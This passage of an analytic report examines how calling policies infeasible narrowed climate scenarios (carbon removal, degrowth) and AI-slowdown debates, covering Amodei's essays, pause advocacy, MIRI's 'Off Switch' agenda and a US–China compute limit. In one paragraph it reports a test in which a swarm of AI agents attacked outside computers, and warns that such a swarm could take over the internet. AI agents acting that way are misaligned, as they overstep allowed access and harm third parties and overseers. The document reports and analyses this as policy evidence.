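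Part of the appeal of carbon removal comes from how the models discount future costs. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $50 today and that removing a tonne in 55 years will cost $200. If the modeller discounts future costs by 5% a year, the $200 counts as about $14, so the cheapest plan is to emit now and remove the carbon later. At a discount rate of 2%, it counts as about $67, and cutting emissions now is cheaper. Heavy use of carbon removal in a scenario may therefore result more from the discount rate than from what engineers can build.

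Critics also object that the energy crops would take a lot of land away from food and wildlife. Keyßer and Lenzen quote the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, who wanted governments to plan on the assumption that removal will not work on a large scale, so that a promise to remove carbon in 2080 does not become an excuse for emitting it today.

### Why they left out a shrinking economy

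Keyßer and Lenzen found that none of the 222 scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C or 2°C had falling global output. Supporters of "degrowth" want rich countries to use much less energy and material while protecting people's wellbeing, and accept that GDP would probably fall as a result. Other researchers had modelled degrowth for single countries but had only just begun to model it for the world.

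To fill the gap, Keyßer and Lenzen built a simple model that links fuel, energy and emissions, and compared 18 scenarios. All were designed to give an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C in 2100. Four of them show the choices:

| Scenario | World economy, 2020–2040 | Renewable energy in 2050 compared with 2019 | Carbon dioxide removed or captured by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use typical of the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, almost no removal | Grows 2.3% a year | 52 times as much | 4 billion tonnes |
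| Very high energy efficiency, almost no removal | Grows 2.4% a year | 24 times | 1 billion tonnes |
| High energy use, heavy removal | Grows 3.5% a year | 10 times | 1,350 billion tonnes |
| Degrowth, almost no removal | Shrinks 0.5% a year | 27 times | 9 billion tonnes |

Degrowth needs about half as much new renewable energy as the typical scenario. It has no such advantage over the high-efficiency scenario, but that scenario requires GDP to decouple from energy use more than three times as fast as in the past. Keyßer and Lenzen doubt this can happen, because people and firms tend to spend what they save through efficiency on things that use more energy.

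The result depends heavily on that doubt. Their model calculates GDP by assuming that it stays tied to energy use at roughly the historical rate, so a sharp fall in energy use must lower GDP. They also apply history unevenly. They treat unprecedented efficiency gains as a serious risk, but a world economy that shrank for twenty years straight would also be unprecedented in modern times. They reply that political limits are softer than technical ones. Political limits are softer than a law of thermodynamics, but how much people spend on bigger cars after buying efficient engines is a soft constraint too.

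If the world economy shrank by 0.5% a year, after twenty years it would be about 10% smaller than at the start, and about 43% smaller than if it had grown by 2.3% a year. Rich countries' output would have to fall much further if poorer countries kept growing. For example, if rich countries produce 60% of the world's output at the start and the rest grow by 2% a year, rich countries' output would have to fall by almost half in twenty years for the total to shrink as in the table. Keyßer and Lenzen admit that the political barriers are tremendous.

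Keyßer and Lenzen call the neglect of degrowth scenarios a self-fulfilling prophecy, because researchers who judge degrowth infeasible don't study it and so keep it on the margins of public debate. But they also say they know of no in-depth study of why modellers left it out. Modellers may have done so without ever dismissing it. They usually enter economic growth as an assumption, partly because they think wellbeing depends on it, so they never test a shrinking economy. The numbers in their models come from growing economies and might not hold in a society that worked and consumed less, as Keyßer and Lenzen point out. And no group of governments asked for degrowth scenarios, as one did for 1.5°C scenarios.

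One common reason for leaving out degrowth scenarios, that they cost too much, is circular. Many models measure the cost of climate policy as lost GDP, so any plan that reduces GDP counts as expensive, whatever it does for people's lives. Modellers who want to exclude degrowth because of its cost should first say what the lost output would have been worth to people.

It is unclear whether a few papers would have changed the politics. Scenarios for 1.5°C helped that target gain support, but governments already backed it. This suggests that modelling can strengthen an idea that has powerful sponsors, but it is weaker evidence that modelling can attract sponsors to an idea that has none. Keyßer and Lenzen's study is still useful to readers who reject degrowth, because it shows how much easier the energy problem becomes when demand falls.

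### Measuring feasibility instead of assuming it

Jewell and Cherp argued in 2019 that analysts should estimate political feasibility from evidence. They ask what exactly has to happen, when and where, and who would do it, then compare the burden on those people with their capacity to bear it. A model that reports the cost to the whole world doesn't show the burden on particular people, such as a politician whose voters work in a coal mine.

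The movement to phase out coal power grew quickly, but it grew where coal was easiest to give up. By 2017, more than 50 countries, states and cities had joined an alliance promising to phase out coal power that doesn't capture its carbon. Most members had plants more than 35 years old, got less than 20% of their electricity from coal, and were rich and openly governed. China, by contrast, had almost half of the world's coal power, and its plants were 12 years old on average and supplied about 70% of its electricity. The alliance's promises would prevent less than 1% of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants.

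High costs don't always prevent action. Germany relied heavily on coal but negotiated an exit that included more than €40 billion for the affected regions. Jewell and Cherp take this as a sign that a rich and capable government can afford what others can't.

The ENGAGE project, which IIASA coordinated, turned this kind of thinking into a scoring system in 2021. Its researchers chose 24 indicators under five headings: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. A scenario gets a low, medium or high level of concern on each indicator in each decade. In the definitions that IIASA gives, low means that the literature documents such a change, medium means that one could plausibly extrapolate to it, and high means that the rate of change would be unprecedented and speculative. These are some of the thresholds:

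| Change within ten years | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in wind power's share of electricity | 10 percentage points | 20 points |
| Rise in nuclear power's share | 5 points | 10 points |
| Rise in the share from bioenergy with carbon capture | 2 points | 5 points |
| Coal power closed early | 20% | 50% |
| Fall in energy demand | 10% | 20% |
| GDP lost compared with a world without the policy | 5% | 10% |

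The system applies the same rules to carbon removal and degrowth. Bioenergy with carbon capture is rated a high concern if its share of electricity rises by more than 5 percentage points in a decade. Degrowth is also rated a high concern, because after ten years output would be about 24% lower than with growth of 2.3% a year. The system rules out neither option and shows what each would require.

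When the researchers scored the IPCC's collection of 1.5°C scenarios for feasibility, they were most concerned about institutions. Many scenarios assumed very fast emissions cuts in regions whose governments might not be able to carry them out, especially in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and the former Soviet countries. Technology caused less concern, unsurprisingly, because modellers already build technical limits into their models. Delaying action by ten years increased the overall concern. A scenario with very low energy demand was disruptive before 2030 but caused fewer problems later.

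The thresholds are debatable, and the researchers published a tool that lets anyone change them. They set the GDP threshold by analogy with spending during the Covid-19 pandemic. Evidence about habits and attitudes was thin, so low scores on those measures may partly reflect missing data.

A bigger problem is that the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a scenario with one high concern and three low ones scores $\sqrt[4]{3 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1} \approx 1.32$, while one with two medium and two low concerns scores $\sqrt[4]{2 \times 2 \times 1 \times 1} \approx 1.41$ and looks less feasible. In politics, the first scenario can easily be the less feasible one, because one veto holder is enough to stop a policy. A scenario's worst score is therefore worth checking as well as its average.

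Researchers have since tried to put such limits into the models instead of scoring the results afterwards. *Climate policy models need to get real about people* (Peng, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) made the case for this. Brutschin (2025) reports scenarios from eight global models that account for slow-growing technologies and regions' differing capacity to cut emissions. These limits raise a question of fairness, because if some countries can't cut quickly and the global emissions limit stays the same, more capable countries have to cut more.

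Modellers share five background stories about the century, covering things like population and economic growth. Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues pointed out in *Climate futures require politics* (2026) that these stories still contain no numbers for political development. A modeller can look up a country's projected income in 2050, but has no agreed figure for how well its government will work.

### How much history can prove

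Historical precedent has sometimes been a poor guide. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. Judging scenarios by past growth would have ruled out some that turned out to be too cautious.

Jewell and Cherp accept that precedent doesn't set a hard limit. Countries have usually needed an economy of more than $50 billion before building nuclear power plants, but Pakistan built one with an economy of $13 billion because it was desperate to keep up with India. They note that such cases are rare. If one exception were enough to dismiss precedent, solar power's success could justify assuming any growth rate for any technology.

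In 2024 Tsimafei Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell compared the prospects for carbon capture with the growth of wind power, nuclear power and other technologies that depended on government policy. Only about 10% of the scenarios they examined stayed within what they considered feasible, and nearly all of those captured less than 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. Their test was generous, because they assumed that far fewer projects would fail than in the past.

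Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels and can improve the design every year, whereas a carbon capture plant is a large project that takes years to build. For this reason, the ENGAGE researchers set stricter thresholds for nuclear power and carbon capture than for wind and solar. Solar power's record is therefore better evidence about batteries, which are also mass-produced, than about carbon capture.

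The number of attempts also matters. If 30 similar countries had seriously attempted a policy and all had failed, the true success rate would probably be below about 10%. If only three had tried and failed, it could still be as high as 63% (both figures are upper limits at 95% confidence, treating the attempts as independent). No rich democracy has deliberately shrunk its economy for twenty years, but none has seriously tried, so there are no failures from which to estimate the chance of success.

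A precedent can also make a policy look easier than it is. In 1990 American power companies cooperated with a law against acid rain that let them trade permits to pollute. Driesen (2019), in *Toward a Populist Political Economy of Climate Disruption*, says that most academic work on climate politics assumes a policy has to win over its opponents in this way. The government's 2015 Clean Power Plan for carbon dioxide also allowed trading, and the government didn't propose to charge for permits, but much of the industry fought the plan, and one company sued before it was final. Driesen argues that companies cooperated in 1990 because they expected regulation whatever they did and trading was the cheaper way to comply, but that by 2015 they thought they could escape regulation altogether.

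Driesen also points out that some of the largest emissions cuts came from policies with other aims, such as France's nuclear programme and Britain's switch from coal to gas. An analyst who looks only at past climate laws will miss these cuts. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in 2024. This is encouraging for rich countries with old coal plants and plenty of gas and wind, but China would have to close much newer plants.

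### Where 1.5°C stands

Jewell and Cherp concluded in 2019 that the world would probably pass 1.5°C. They expected renewable energy, nuclear power and the end of coal to become feasible in most countries eventually, but almost certainly not within the one or two decades available.

Predictions that warming would pass 1.5°C look right so far. 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Scientists judge the limit by an average over about twenty years, so one year doesn't show that it has been passed. But in November 2025 the UN Environment Programme said that the long-term average would very likely pass 1.5°C within the next decade. The same month, the Global Carbon Project estimated that the world could emit only another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below the limit. That is about four years of emissions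 at the current rate.

It is hard to blame pessimists for this, because governments had officially adopted the target and modellers had given them ninety ways to reach it. People underestimate how many others support climate policy, which may have lost it some votes but doesn't explain why China's coal plants are young.

The temperature could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, as it did in most of the ninety scenarios. The IPCC estimates that lowering it by 0.1°C requires removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Even if all 600 billion tonnes in Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell's estimate came out of the air, the world would cool by less than 0.3°C, and much of that amount would instead be captured at power stations and factories that burn fossil fuels. A return from 1.6°C or 1.7°C is therefore conceivable, but a return from 2°C would need far more removal than they consider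 feasible based on history.

Although Jewell and Cherp were pessimistic about meeting the 1.5°C limit, they wanted more research on the options, including carbon removal, especially if the world was going to pass the limit. They also wrote that if the evidence against 1.5°C became overwhelming, it would help people to understand how warm a world they had to prepare for.

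## AI policy: what was called impossible and what was then studied

Climate modellers put their scenarios in a public collection, so anyone can look up which futures they left out. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have no such collection. To tell whether they neglected a policy because they thought it was impossible, we have to rely on what they wrote at the time, what they remember, and when the first serious studies appeared.

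A policy of slowing AI down can take several forms. A slowdown reduces the speed of development, a pause stops some kind of development for a while, and a moratorium is a legal ban that lasts for a long or indefinite time. An argument that a moratorium is politically infeasible may not apply to a slowdown.

### "Of course not"

A few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had "dismissed and ignored" the idea of slowing it down. In her caricature of the conversations around her, people spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI and give up because it is too hard. They then refuse to consider stopping dangerous AI because that would mean coordinating a lot of people.

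Grace's main objection was that researchers worked very hard to overcome enormous technical obstacles but treated political obstacles as a reason not to start, although nobody had shown that the political ones were bigger. She wasn't sure that anyone should try to slow AI down, and only wanted people to think about it properly before ruling it out. She also admitted that she saw only a small part of a large field, and that some people discussed related ideas under other names, such as moving money from riskier research to safer research.

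She listed ten objections she had heard or read. Only two or three are claims that slowing AI can't be done, because too many people would have to agree or because regulators don't understand the technology. Most of the others are claims that it would be useless or harmful. For example, careful companies might slow down while reckless ones carried on, or safety research might work best just before dangerous AI arrives. Someone who rejects a slowdown for these reasons has at least considered its merits, so the list is some evidence against her complaint. But she had spent months raising the subject with people, and some of them may have thought of their reasons only when she asked.

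Grace also argued that people exaggerate how radical restraint would be. American regulators banned human trials of a vaccine against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even without an explicit agreement. Slowing AI wouldn't have to involve a world treaty either. Companies could agree on when to pause, journals could publish less about dangerous methods, or governments could restrict the supply of chips.

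Genetic enhancement is her best example, because it might make a country more competitive. But a country that enhanced its babies would wait about twenty years for the benefit, while an AI company can sell a new model within months. Her list also contains only technologies that people did restrain, so it can't show how often restraint works.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies in an open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The companies did not pause, but people were now discussing the idea.

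More than three years later, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, was still asking people to name the obstacle. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all called AI a huge danger, and Grace asked whether anyone thought a mutual pause wouldn't happen if the four of them decided on one. Grace also asked whether none of them had the phone number of China's leader, or whether they had nothing he wanted.

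These are fair questions with some answers. Competition law may forbid rival companies to agree to hold back their products, and other companies would still be free to carry on. The biggest gap is in the words "if they decided", because Grace assumes that the four men want a pause and can't arrange one. Someone can think AI is very dangerous and still prefer to build it.

### Whether advocates hid what they wanted

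In 2023, Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe accused people in AI safety of concealing their real views. The two had discussed pauses and moratoriums with researchers, investors and politicians. They said too many people thought it would be great to stop progress towards AI that matches humans at most tasks, but considered this infeasible and so supported something feasible instead. According to Leahy and Gabe, these people also expected to be taken less seriously if they admitted what they really wanted, so they chose their words carefully without telling an outright lie.

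Leahy and Gabe called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also thought it was bad strategy, and told people who felt trapped by the Overton window that "YOU ARE the Overton window." When they argued that AI development should stop, they often heard that most people in AI safety disagreed. If many of those people privately agreed, their silence was helping to make a stop infeasible, which would be pluralistic ignorance among experts.

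Readers of the post made two good objections. One pointed out that someone can want a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That isn't dishonest unless she hides her preference for $20, and Hutt's two programmes were a way of doing this openly. Another reader asked whether most people at the AI companies and their main charitable funder really believed that AI progress should stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe were treating honest disagreement as dishonesty. The post can't settle this, since it describes private conversations and gives no count of the people who reasoned this way.

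A third reader gave a public example. In May 2023 a senator asked Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Altman talked about jobs. When another witness complained that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". His answers were evasive, but if he was hiding his fear, he stopped two weeks later, when he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also didn't say in the exchange whether he wanted a pause, which was what Leahy and Gabe cared about.

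Other people in AI safety defended keeping quiet about a pause. They argued that advocates who openly support one lose credibility they need for smaller measures. Opponents of a modest reporting rule can quote its sponsor's support for a pause and say that she wants to give up America's lead in technology. The rule itself is much harder to attack, because it only requires companies to provide information.

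California provides some evidence for this. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. But opponents had called SB 1047 extreme even though it didn't ask for a pause, so moderation gives only limited protection against that charge. Groups were openly demanding a pause when SB 53 became law, which suggests that their demands didn't ruin its chances. The demands may even have made the bill look reasonable by comparison.

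In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the same dilemma from the inside. He wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and data about jobs. "These are not enough," he added, "but they have felt like all that was possible." This is the clearest testimony that beliefs about feasibility narrowed the range of policies advocates promoted. It doesn't confirm the whole of Leahy and Gabe's charge, because Amodei doesn't say that he secretly wanted to stop AI. He also says they chose these policies partly because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have targeted the wrong ones.

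In September 2023 Anthropic adopted one of the feasible alternatives, a Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to have certain safeguards in place before developing more dangerous models, and pledged to pause if it couldn't provide them. Leahy and Gabe complained that advocates were promoting such policies instead of a stop. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

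Anthropic's original promise was easy to adopt and easy to drop because the company needed nobody else's consent to do either. It lasted less than two and a half years. Advocates who chose it over a pause because it was more feasible were right about the chance of getting it, but they overestimated how likely it was to last.

### What changed between Amodei's essays

On 26 January 2026, a month before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was simple, and that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to convince them to stop or to enforce a promise.

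Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. On the pace of AI development, Amodei proposed only "a slight moderation". Democracies could slow autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was helping to build its own successors, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computers, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei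 feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Both reasons make a slowdown more desirable, but neither shows that it had become easier to arrange. Amodei's January judgement about feasibility may therefore have been partly a judgement that the drawbacks of slowing outweighed the benefits. But fear can also make a slowdown more feasible by overcoming other people's unwillingness, and there are signs that this happened too.

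In late July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) says they included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Employees who had worried about this alone could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors agreed. Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Her account is second-hand and gives no numbers. The employees also asked only for the ability to slow down, and signing a letter is much easier than delaying a product.

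The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay on the day he published it, five months after Grace asked why these four powerful men couldn't agree. It is less clear what they agreed on. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If that is what he endorsed, he was supporting slower releases but not slower development.

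The obstacle abroad had hardly changed. Amodei still wanted to keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, and he proposed working with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". President Trump and Chinese state media both attacked the idea within days. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto concluded that "it ain't happening", because the decision lay with the US and Chinese governments, but he analyzed the proposal anyway.

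Amodei's proposal had changed as well, though it is hard to say by how much. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast. That sounds like January's slight moderation. But he also hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. If it would otherwise take *T* years to get there and the slowdown adds *d* years, the average speed of progress falls by

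$$\frac{d}{T + d}$$

| Years to critical capability without a slowdown | Fall in average speed if it takes one more year | Fall if it takes two more years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

In January, Amodei thought that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. On that timetable, an extra year or two means cutting the speed of progress by between a third and two-thirds, which most people would call substantial. On a ten-year timetable, it would be slight. (The same sum applies to the January plan if the democracies had spent a year or two of their lead on caution. The essays may be closer in substance than their wording suggests.)

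### Infeasible for whom?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but he was convinced that the industry had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He suggested legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

His position is consistent, since a slowdown isn't a pause, but "infeasible" needs an actor. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took Amodei to mean a pause by Anthropic or by the United States without China. He wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. That is a good request, because Amodei's objections depend on who would stop:

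| Who would stop | Objection in Amodei's essays | What the objection shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alone | Other companies would build the same thing nearly as fast | Anthropic could stop, but it might do little good |
| All AI companies in democratic countries | Authoritarian countries would carry on, and some agreements between companies need government support | The pause might be dangerous, and the companies would need legal help |
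| All countries | He doesn't see how to convince authoritarian governments or enforce a deal | The pause may be politically infeasible |

Only the last row is mainly about whether a pause could happen. In the first row, Amodei could order the pause himself, so calling it infeasible would confuse unwillingness with inability. His stronger argument is that pausing would be futile, though Anthropic is one of the rivals that other companies cite as their reason to continue.

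The September essay also leaves room for a pause that includes China, even though Amodei thought one was out of reach. It describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. If Amodei also thinks a pause by everyone would be undesirable, he should say so, because then no progress with China would change his answer.

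Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check a promise like this, and Anthropic had dropped a more definite one nine months earlier.

Anthropic has started on one part of the September plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI promised to do the same. By December, Zvi thought both companies were doing useful things but not giving the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The evaluators matter for feasibility because companies are more likely to slow down together if someone can check that none of them is cheating. But evaluators would need a way to measure the frontier that the companies are supposed to pace, and in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan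 Lambert argues that nobody can measure it.

### Did the experts forget?

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (June 2026), Holly Elmore claimed that people were already forgetting how hopeless a pause had seemed. Elmore organises PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause. She recalls that when she started, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was "all but impossible, technically and politically". She gives four examples of how much has changed since then.

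The experts had told her that the public supported a pause but didn't care much about it. Three years later, she writes, Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion and guns. Such rankings depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. If this one is right, the experts described public opinion in 2023 correctly but were wrong to treat it as lasting.

The experts had also thought that politicians would find extinction too weird to discuss. In response, Elmore cites Mitt Romney, the former senator and presidential candidate, who she says called it "our highest and most urgent national priority". He is a good counterexample, though not a recent convert. In April 2024 he and three other senators had already proposed a framework for extreme AI risks such as biological weapons, and that December he introduced a bill on the subject, which didn't become law.

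Elmore's third example is the easiest to check. On 12 June the American government used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models. She wrote the next day that this was "a partial pause in one swoop". Perez, drawing on reports in the New York Times and Axios and on Anthropic's own statements, confirms that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. He adds that the company restored access in stages, and that Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July. The order stopped people from using two finished models for less than three weeks, but it didn't require Anthropic to stop developing new ones. It does show that a government can act very fast against a product, which some of Elmore's experts might have doubted.

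Her last example is David Sacks, who had said as the White House's AI adviser, "We’ve got to let the private sector cook." In June 2026 he shared a passage from a New York Times opinion piece and wrote "Yes" above it. According to Elmore, the passage said that if any of the AI executives' dire warnings were true, development should stop immediately. Someone who thinks the warnings are false can agree with that and still oppose every kind of pause. In September, ChinaTalk listed a "Sacks clap-back" among the reactions to Amodei's call for slower progress, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

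Elmore's examples show that AI politics moved quickly, but they don't show that experts forgot what they had said. Testing that would require asking the same experts what they believed in 2023 and comparing their answers with a record from the time. Elmore relies on her own memory of the Berkeley conversations. Grace's essay and Leahy and Gabe's post make her account more credible, since both date from around then and describe similar attitudes.

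The closest written example is from Amodei. In January 2026 he looked back on the previous few years and concluded that slowing AI was untenable because others would carry on. In September he wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time, and the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. That objection is reasonable, but it is about whether a pause would have been useful. He may well have believed both things throughout, but someone who read only the September essay wouldn't learn that he had earlier called substantial slowing untenable.

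### What people went on to study

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent most of its first two decades on technical research and building up the field, then began to turn towards policy in mid-2023. Two years later, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published the institute's list of about 400 research questions, grouped by four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The United States could race to control the technology, governments could leave companies mostly alone, or countries could hold each other back with threats of sabotage. Barnett and Scher prefer the fourth, in which countries build an "Off Switch" and eventually use it to halt the most advanced AI development everywhere.

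An Off Switch is the technology, laws and institutions that the world would need to halt AI on demand. The proposal is to give governments this ability so that they can use it "if and when" the political will exists, and it does not assume that they are ready to halt AI now. Treasury officials followed the same reasoning when they wrote a bank rescue plan in the spring of 2008, when Congress would have refused it. This approach also makes the proposal easier to support, because someone who opposes a halt today may still want to be able to order one in an emergency.

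They ask some practical questions, including which computers inspectors would need to watch after a halt began, how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce it, and how AI companies should respond to an emergency. Other questions concern the obstacle itself, such as how to persuade different countries that the danger is real. They also acknowledge that their preferred course would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits, and isn't a complete strategy.

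Barnett and Scher's list of questions is only the start of an analysis, and they expected their own team to make progress on a small part of it. They also rated the four courses themselves and gave the Off Switch the best scores on most of the dangers they considered. Readers who think extinction is unlikely would give more weight to the downsides of delay and could rank the courses differently.

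The law has received less attention. In October 2026 Perez, a law professor, surveyed 40 laws, bills and official guidelines on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again. The European Union, for example, requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but rarely gives enough detail to settle who may press it and when.

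Perez addresses halting AI systems that are already running, rather than slowing the development of new ones. His work still helps test the claim that nobody can stop AI, because it separates a lack of legal power from a lack of technical means. He had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, the missing means were mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents.

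Missing authority is a soft constraint, because a legislature can supply it. A law alone can't give engineers the ability to halt a thousand cooperating agents, though it can require companies to work on the problem. The 80% figure probably overstates how hard AI is to stop, since a collection of harmful incidents is unlikely to include systems that someone switched off before they did harm.

### How much the label narrowed research

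The testimony and the dates suggest that calling a slowdown impossible narrowed what people studied, but they don't measure the effect. Grace, Elmore, and Leahy and Gabe all wanted the idea to get more attention, so they were likely to notice when it was ignored. Amodei's admission is somewhat stronger evidence because he was describing his own side's choices, but it concerns the policies advocates promoted, not the ones researchers studied.

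Researchers may have neglected an AI pause because it was called infeasible, and the dates fit that explanation: Grace complained of neglect in 2022, MIRI changed direction in 2023, and its research agenda appeared in 2025. But the dates also fit a simpler explanation, which is that AI improved very quickly in those years and interest in every kind of AI policy grew with it. Before 2022, researchers may have ignored a pause because there was little worth pausing, just as modellers produced few 1.5°C scenarios before governments asked for them.

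A researcher could separate the two explanations by measuring what share of AI policy studies examined slowing or stopping development each year. Suppose that one study in 50 did so in 2021 and 20 in 1,000 did so in 2025. The number would have grown twentyfold, but the share would be 2% in both years, so the growth of the field would explain the whole increase. If the share had risen to 10%, something besides the size of the field must have changed, though it might be the evidence of danger rather than the label.

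Funders' files could be more useful here than the published record, which leaves out studies that nobody paid for. Funders could search them for rejected proposals on slowing AI and read the reviewers' comments. If reviewers turned down good proposals on the grounds that no government would ever agree, that would be direct evidence that the label narrowed research. If funders received hardly any such proposals, researchers may have ruled the subject out themselves, or simply have been interested in something else.

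## A full test: can the United States and China agree to slow frontier AI?

Arguments that nobody can slow AI down usually end with China, as Amodei's did in January 2026. The argument could be stated as a single claim: "A binding US–China limit on training frontier AI by the end of 2028 is politically infeasible." (Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time.) This is more specific than most uses of the label because it includes a policy and a date, but it leaves out who would make the attempt, how hard they would try and what would defeat them.

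### Restating the claim

Suppose a binding limit means that both countries ban training a model with more than a stated amount of computing power, and that each can check whether the other obeys. The American president is the obvious person to attempt this. He would have to tell negotiators to seek the limit, offer China something in return and ask Congress for any laws he needed. He would succeed if the limit came into force by 31 December 2028 and was still in force a year later. An opponent could then say, "Even if the president makes this a priority from early 2027, he has less than a 10% chance, because Xi Jinping would refuse inspections."

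No hard constraint rules out the limit, so the argument is about how likely it is. The deadline matters a lot because Donald Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, is the only president likely to attempt it in time. A forecast for 2030 would depend partly on who wins the 2028 election. Treaties are also slow. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, took about 22 months from the announcement of talks to entry into force, even though inspectors from the two sides had been visiting each other's missile bases since 1988. AI negotiators would have about the same amount of time, without that history of inspections to build on.

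### Who could stop it

Trump has the strongest veto on the American side, because Congress can override him on a law but can't negotiate with China in his place. When company leaders called for slower progress in September 2026, he said he worried about giving up America's edge over China. He also accepted a need for some regulation, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that a day later he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

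On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and those measures don't include a limit on training.

Trump's tone changed after his party lost the midterm elections. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. But eleven days later, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said AI was almost entirely good and that the United States would not let "globalist" regulation control or stifle it, according to Veja's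 *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

A limit that bound China equally would ease much of the fear of falling behind, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who opposes international rules on principle. Trump has shifted his position slightly on safeguards but hasn't publicly shifted it on slowing down.

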